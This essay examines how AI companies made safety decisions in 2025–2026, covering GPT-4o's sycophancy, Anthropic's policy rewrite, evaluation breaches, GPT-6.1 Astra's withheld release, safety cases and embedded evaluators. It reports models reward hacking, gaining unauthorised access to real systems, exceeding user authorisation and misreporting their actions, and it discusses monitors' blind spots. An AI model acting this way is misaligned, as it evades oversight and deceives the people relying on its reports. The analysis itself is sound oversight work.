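The numbers were also weaker evidence than they seemed. One change in the update rewarded the model during training when users gave its answers a thumbs-up, and the trial with users also counted thumbs-up. A model that had learned to please people would do well on that measure, so the trial was unlikely to reveal that it had learned to please them too much.

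The testers resemble the neonatal nurses who noticed infections before they could explain how. They also had some practice, since OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. But OpenAI did not report how often testers had felt uneasy about versions that turned out fine. Suppose 10 updates in 100 are bad, and testers feel uneasy about 80% of the bad ones and 30% of the good ones. They would be uneasy about 8 bad updates and 27 good ones, so their unease would be justified only 23% of the time. Delaying every update that worried them would still be worthwhile if a bad release did more than about 3.4 times as much harm as a needless delay (27 ÷ 8). A company could replace these invented figures with real ones by recording its testers' doubts before each launch.

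OpenAI promised to let behaviour problems, including deception and unreliability, block a launch even when the metrics looked good. It also promised to test for sycophancy and, for some updates, to run an early trial with volunteers. The new rule gives testers' judgment a formal role, but only as a reason to block a launch, which is safer than using it to justify one.

### Replacing the promise to pause

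In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3.0. According to GovAI, the old policy tied each level of dangerous capability to the safeguards needed to keep risk acceptable. If the safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", according to the original wording quoted by PC Gamer. Under version 3.0, the firm commitments to delay depend on what competitors have and do.

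This was a rewrite of the policy rather than a waiver, because no particular model was waiting for permission. But a rewrite may allow many models that the old rule would have stopped, whereas a waiver allows only one, and the people who approve a rewrite never have to name any of those models. The policy had always allowed Anthropic to revise it, even if many outsiders understood the pledge as binding.

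In its announcement, Anthropic said that it had learned a great deal about the policy's benefits and shortcomings in more than two years. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, summarised Anthropic's assessment as mixed. On the positive side, Anthropic had built stronger safeguards, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar frameworks, and the idea had entered state law in California and New York. However, companies and experts still disagreed about how dangerous particular models were, especially in biology, and governments had acted slowly. A pledge to pause makes most sense if competitors copy it or governments impose it on everyone. Otherwise, a company that pauses may lose its position while other companies' models create much the same danger.

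The blogger objected that Anthropic had replaced hard barriers with arguments that seem reasonable to Anthropic itself, and that it had already changed some requirements when they became inconvenient. The objection is serious because a promise to stop is most valuable when the company has a lot to lose by stopping, and a company under pressure will find it easier to write a persuasive argument than to break a clear promise in public. The counterargument is that a pledge the company no longer expected to keep would have falsely reassured the public.

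Anthropic's use of its new discretion is some evidence about who was right. In the same month, it threw away three days of training on a model called Mythos Preview after seeing signs of reward hacking (earning rewards in training without doing the task properly). In April it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month, and in the summer it paused riskier training for several weeks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) presents such steps as putting safety ahead of speed and cites no clause requiring them. So its staff do interrupt work without a rule requiring it. But each interruption was fairly short, and none clearly made Anthropic fall behind its competitors, so they are weak evidence of what it would do in the situation that the old pledge was for.

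### Evaluations without enough supervision

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several models, the models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In late July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. Both companies had run the models without the safeguards that customers get, because those safeguards would have hidden what the models could do. The main protection was therefore how the tests were set up and supervised. The companies' safety frameworks deal mostly with how to respond to test results, and much less with how to run a dangerous test safely.

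OpenAI already had software that checks models' written reasoning for bad behaviour. It covered many training runs and most internal coding work, but not these evaluations. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that the company's current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. But OpenAI had used the incident to make the monitors better at recognising this kind of behaviour, so they would probably do less well against something unfamiliar.

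People had also seen warning signs. In late May, an internal team saw a model reach the internet when it should not have. In early July, after an outage, the security team opened an incident, fixed the problems it knew about, and let the evaluations resume within days. The leaders handling the July incident did not understand the significance of the May activity. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as missing and failing to act on several warnings.

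OpenAI's staff stopped the tests in July but lifted the stop on incomplete information. The team that saw the first signs may have needed better judgment to interpret them. The leaders who restarted the tests mainly needed to hear from that team, much as the operators at Three Mile Island needed to hear about a similar fault at a plant in Ohio.

Anthropic's three incidents happened in an outside company's test environment where internet access had been left open by mistake. The models had been told they had no access. Anthropic acknowledges that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the environment's configuration, and had generally reviewed only a sample of the records afterwards. According to a letter from US Representative Casar's office, the earliest incident went unnoticed for about three months, and Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI disclosed its own failure.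 In a separate incident, the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given a Claude model internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions. Anthropic later admitted that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe, and added tests for it.

Nobody at either company seems to have considered the danger and decided to accept it. The clearest examples of waivers came earlier, during model training. Automated monitors at Anthropic flagged faulty training tasks, such as those a model could complete only by cheating, and a person had to decide whether each flag was correct. By spring 2026, faults were appearing faster than staff could deal with them. Reviewers dismissed some correct flags as false alarms, which left faulty tasks in use for longer. Anthropic suspects that such tasks contributed to the incidents.

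This resembles the worked example in which reviewers who could waive alarms waived some true ones. Anthropic has not published how many flags reviewers dismissed correctly, so outsiders cannot tell whether the reviewers' discretion did more harm than good. The company found problems in more than 10% of its training environments during the April freeze, which suggests that flags deserved serious attention.

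Both companies have since made alarms harder to dismiss. Anthropic is tightening its criteria for overruling a flag. At OpenAI, an automated monitor now pages security and research staff at any hour about the most severe alerts, and they are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers. The staff on call may also end an experiment. Of the powers in either company's published rules, this is the closest to the one nurses had in Michigan, although it covers experiments and not releases.

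OpenAI soon had to use the new arrangements. On 20 September, a model in training reached a public chatbot although it was supposed to be offline. Monitoring software raised the alarm within 15 minutes and a person began looking at it three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. In July, OpenAI had taken eleven days to notice that its models had regained internet access. But Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the September training run did not stop until about two and a half hours later. If OpenAI classed the alert as severe, its rule called for a pause within roughly 50 minutes of the breach, so staff apparently acted more slowly than the rule expected. OpenAI then halted other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models while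 it added safeguards.

### Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned, because the model did worse than its predecessor on tests of alignment, meaning how well a model does what people want. The model sometimes went beyond what users had authorised without asking, and it did not always report its actions accurately. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

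The capability thresholds in the Preparedness Framework do not directly address this problem. OpenAI's promise after the GPT-4o episode to let deception block a launch is more relevant, but the company still had to decide how much deception was too much. Jain told reporters that the model had become less "lazy" on difficult tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk that the model would persist in ways nobody had authorised. Researchers had raised concerns during internal testing, according to a Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. OpenAI therefore pulled the model on a judgment that went beyond the capability thresholds.

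This was a better decision than the one about GPT-4o, but also an easier one. GPT-4o's tests looked good and only some testers were uneasy, whereas GPT-6.1 Astra's tests looked bad, so the case does not show whether OpenAI would keep its promise to stop a launch over testers' doubts alone. OpenAI also lost relatively little by waiting, since the previous Astra model was less than a month old. A model that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is also a poor product, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the decision on television as part of the normal course of business. A release would also have been embarrassing, because the company had paused training over another model's behaviour only days earlier.

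The decision is good evidence that alignment tests can lead a company to stop a launch when safety, quality and reputation are all reasons to stop. It is much weaker evidence that they would do so when safety staff distrust a model that customers would love.

OpenAI has made a similar decision about internal use. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes letting a limited group of staff use a model that could work on one task for a long time. After seeing failures that the existing tests had missed, OpenAI paused access, built new tests and monitoring, and then restored limited access. The later rules were based on practical experience, as the infection rules were based on the nurses' experience.

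OpenAI hopes to train GPT-6.1 Astra's base model further and use it in later versions. If the company keeps training the model until it passes the same tests, passing them will become weaker evidence, because the model may have learned to do well on those particular tests. The user trial of GPT-4o had this weakness. Staff would need some tests that played no part in the retraining.

### Safety cases before training continues

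Companies made most of these decisions after a model existed. OpenAI's September 2026 proposal would move the decision earlier by requiring a safety case, or documentation approaching one, before a frontier training run continues. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the processes the company had introduced. It also described a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use, and from there to the public.

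A safety case requires staff to explain why a test result supports their conclusion, while a checklist can confirm only that they ran the test. The explanation lets a reviewer challenge a particular step. Suppose staff claim that a monitor will catch any model that tries to reach the internet, and cite a replay of the July incident in which the monitor caught the model. A good reviewer would ask whether anyone had used that incident to improve the monitor. If so, staff need evidence from an incident that the monitor's builders had never seen.

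The method also puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. The engineers at Thiokol lost that protection before the Challenger launch.

People who write a safety case usually expect to show that the system is safe, and this has caused problems in older industries. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Its manufacturer had completed a safety case the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found that the safety case had missed the danger largely because everyone involved assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service must be safe. An AI company that has released a dozen models without a catastrophe could easily make the same assumption when it writes the safety case for its next model.

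A safety case may also rest on evidence too weak to support a strong argument, even if it is written honestly. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that test results are very difficult to make informative beyond the specific settings of the test. A safety case at least makes that weakness visible, but this helps only if reviewers are willing to reject a case because of it.

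At present, each company would judge its own cases by its own standard. thezvi reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create a joint standards body by early 2027. Its standards could give a company's reviewers a reason to reject an argument that their managers like, if they are more specific than "sufficient".

### Remedies for systems and for staff

After each failure the companies listed what they would change. The table sorts the main remedies in their own reports into four kinds.

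| Case | Technical controls | New rules | New reviewers | Staff training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Tests for sycophancy, better automated tests | Behaviour problems can block a launch | Volunteers in an early trial | None listed |
| OpenAI's evaluations | Isolation, monitoring, alignment training for models | When to escalate, who can stop or restart a run | None in the plan itself | None listed |
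| Anthropic's evaluations | Real-time blocking, stronger isolation, repaired training tasks | Practices for outside testers, stricter criteria for dismissing flags | METR, for an independent review | None listed |

The incident report OpenAI published in August contains the most detailed plan, with 34 numbered measures. By a rough count, 28 are technical controls, such as cutting off network access or rewarding models for honesty. The other six are mainly rules about when staff must escalate a problem, which teams must respond and who decides. The plan includes a great deal of training for models but none for staff.

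Another reader might put two or three of these measures under different headings, but none could reasonably be classed as a course, a rehearsal or supervised practice for the people who make the decisions. The companies may run such training without mentioning it, as they do with many other routine activities, but a company uses a public plan to list what it thinks will prevent the next incident.

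The closest the companies came to training was reassigning staff. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers to safeguards and security. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its earlier work. OpenAI also redirected staff. People who spend months hardening systems presumably learn something about how systems fail, but the reassignments were meant to get the work done, and neither company reported measuring what anyone learned.

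Companies have good reasons to start with technical controls. They can install a blocking system within weeks and check whether it works. A person cannot watch hundreds of models acting at once, and software is not affected by fatigue or the prospect of a bonus. Better training would not have helped an employee much in July if no monitor was running to alert her.

Even so, at least two of the failures involved skills that people might learn. The first was judging whether a flag on a training task was a false alarm. Reviewers do this often, and Anthropic's month of repairs must have identified faults in many tasks. Anthropic could give reviewers those tasks, mixed with sound ones, and tell them how many faults they missed. The second was recognising in late May that an odd observation mattered to people on another team. Flight crews practise this kind of communication in simulators. The slow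 response on 20 September suggests that OpenAI staff also need to rehearse the new 30-minute rule, since people who have never stopped an expensive training run may hesitate the first time.

### What companies leave out

All these accounts come from companies that chose what to publish, usually the company that made the mistake. Anyone who used GPT-4o could see its flattery, and Hugging Face had reported the attack before OpenAI recognised its own part in it. A bad decision that harms nobody outside the company may never become public. Even OpenAI's long incident report left questions open. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes them alongside the report's findings.

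Companies do not see all their near misses either. Anthropic found its three incidents because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. It also discovered that filters meant to block help with biological weapons had not run on conversations with contractors for eleven months up to April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic disclosed this in a Risk Report in August, which supports requiring such reports. Outsiders still cannot know how many similar gaps remain undiscovered.

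OpenAI and Anthropic supplied every case here. Comparing companies by their published incidents would be a mistake, because a company that investigated less and published less would look safer. A frank report can also help anyone who wants to sue the company, so its lawyers may advise it to write a shorter one.

Good decisions are also missing from the record, because nobody writes a blog post when an evaluator quietly persuades her team to run another week of tests and the tests find nothing. The published cases may therefore make judgment at these companies look worse than it usually is. They may also make it look better, if the companies mainly publicise the decisions to stop that they are proud of.

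### Evaluators inside the companies

Outsiders with enough access could fill some of these gaps. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring independent evaluators into the company with access like an employee's, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Over the next two months, the companies worked out what this would involve.

Anthropic first chose Accenture, a consulting firm whose AI business, Faculty, would lead the work. Anthropic would pay for the work directly, and the two companies already ran a joint business group. These ties create a conflict of interest long familiar in auditing. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that a group of evaluators had published an open letter against such commercial ties.

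The right to publish was harder to settle. As recently as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish because they feared trade secrets would reach competitors, according to two unnamed people in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions, though it did reserve the right to approve reports by firms new to the work. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information but not to approve whole reports.

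Ten days later Anthropic announced much better terms for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Six METR staff would have desks at the company and roughly the same access as its own risk evaluators, except to customer data, legal advice and model design. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance and cannot veto METR's findings. If METR thinks the redactions are excessive, it can say so publicly.

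OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators, including METR and Apollo Research, on 16 November. Six people from Apollo will spend four months studying whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice. OpenAI may request the removal of confidential material, but not of findings simply because they are unfavourable. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that their access falls short of what Altman had promised.

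The announced terms cover what evaluators may see and publish. Evaluators can inform a decision, but the companies still make it. The ability to publish may give evaluators some influence in advance, because an executive who expects METR to describe how she overruled her testers has a reason to listen to them first. Boeing's authorised engineers were in nearly the opposite position, since they had formal authority to withhold approval but little independence from their managers.

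Outsiders depend on employees to tell them about such disagreements. Apollo can publish what OpenAI's staff tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it another way, though Apollo may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. The most revealing fact in the GPT-4o case was that some testers felt uneasy, and an evaluator would probably learn that only by talking to them.

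Staff may also be reluctant to talk to outside evaluators. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October, and CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believed it was because of how they had communicated with evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said the three had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. One of the two wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak to third parties. Outsiders cannot tell which account is right, but the dismissals may discourage employees from sharing doubts with evaluators either way.
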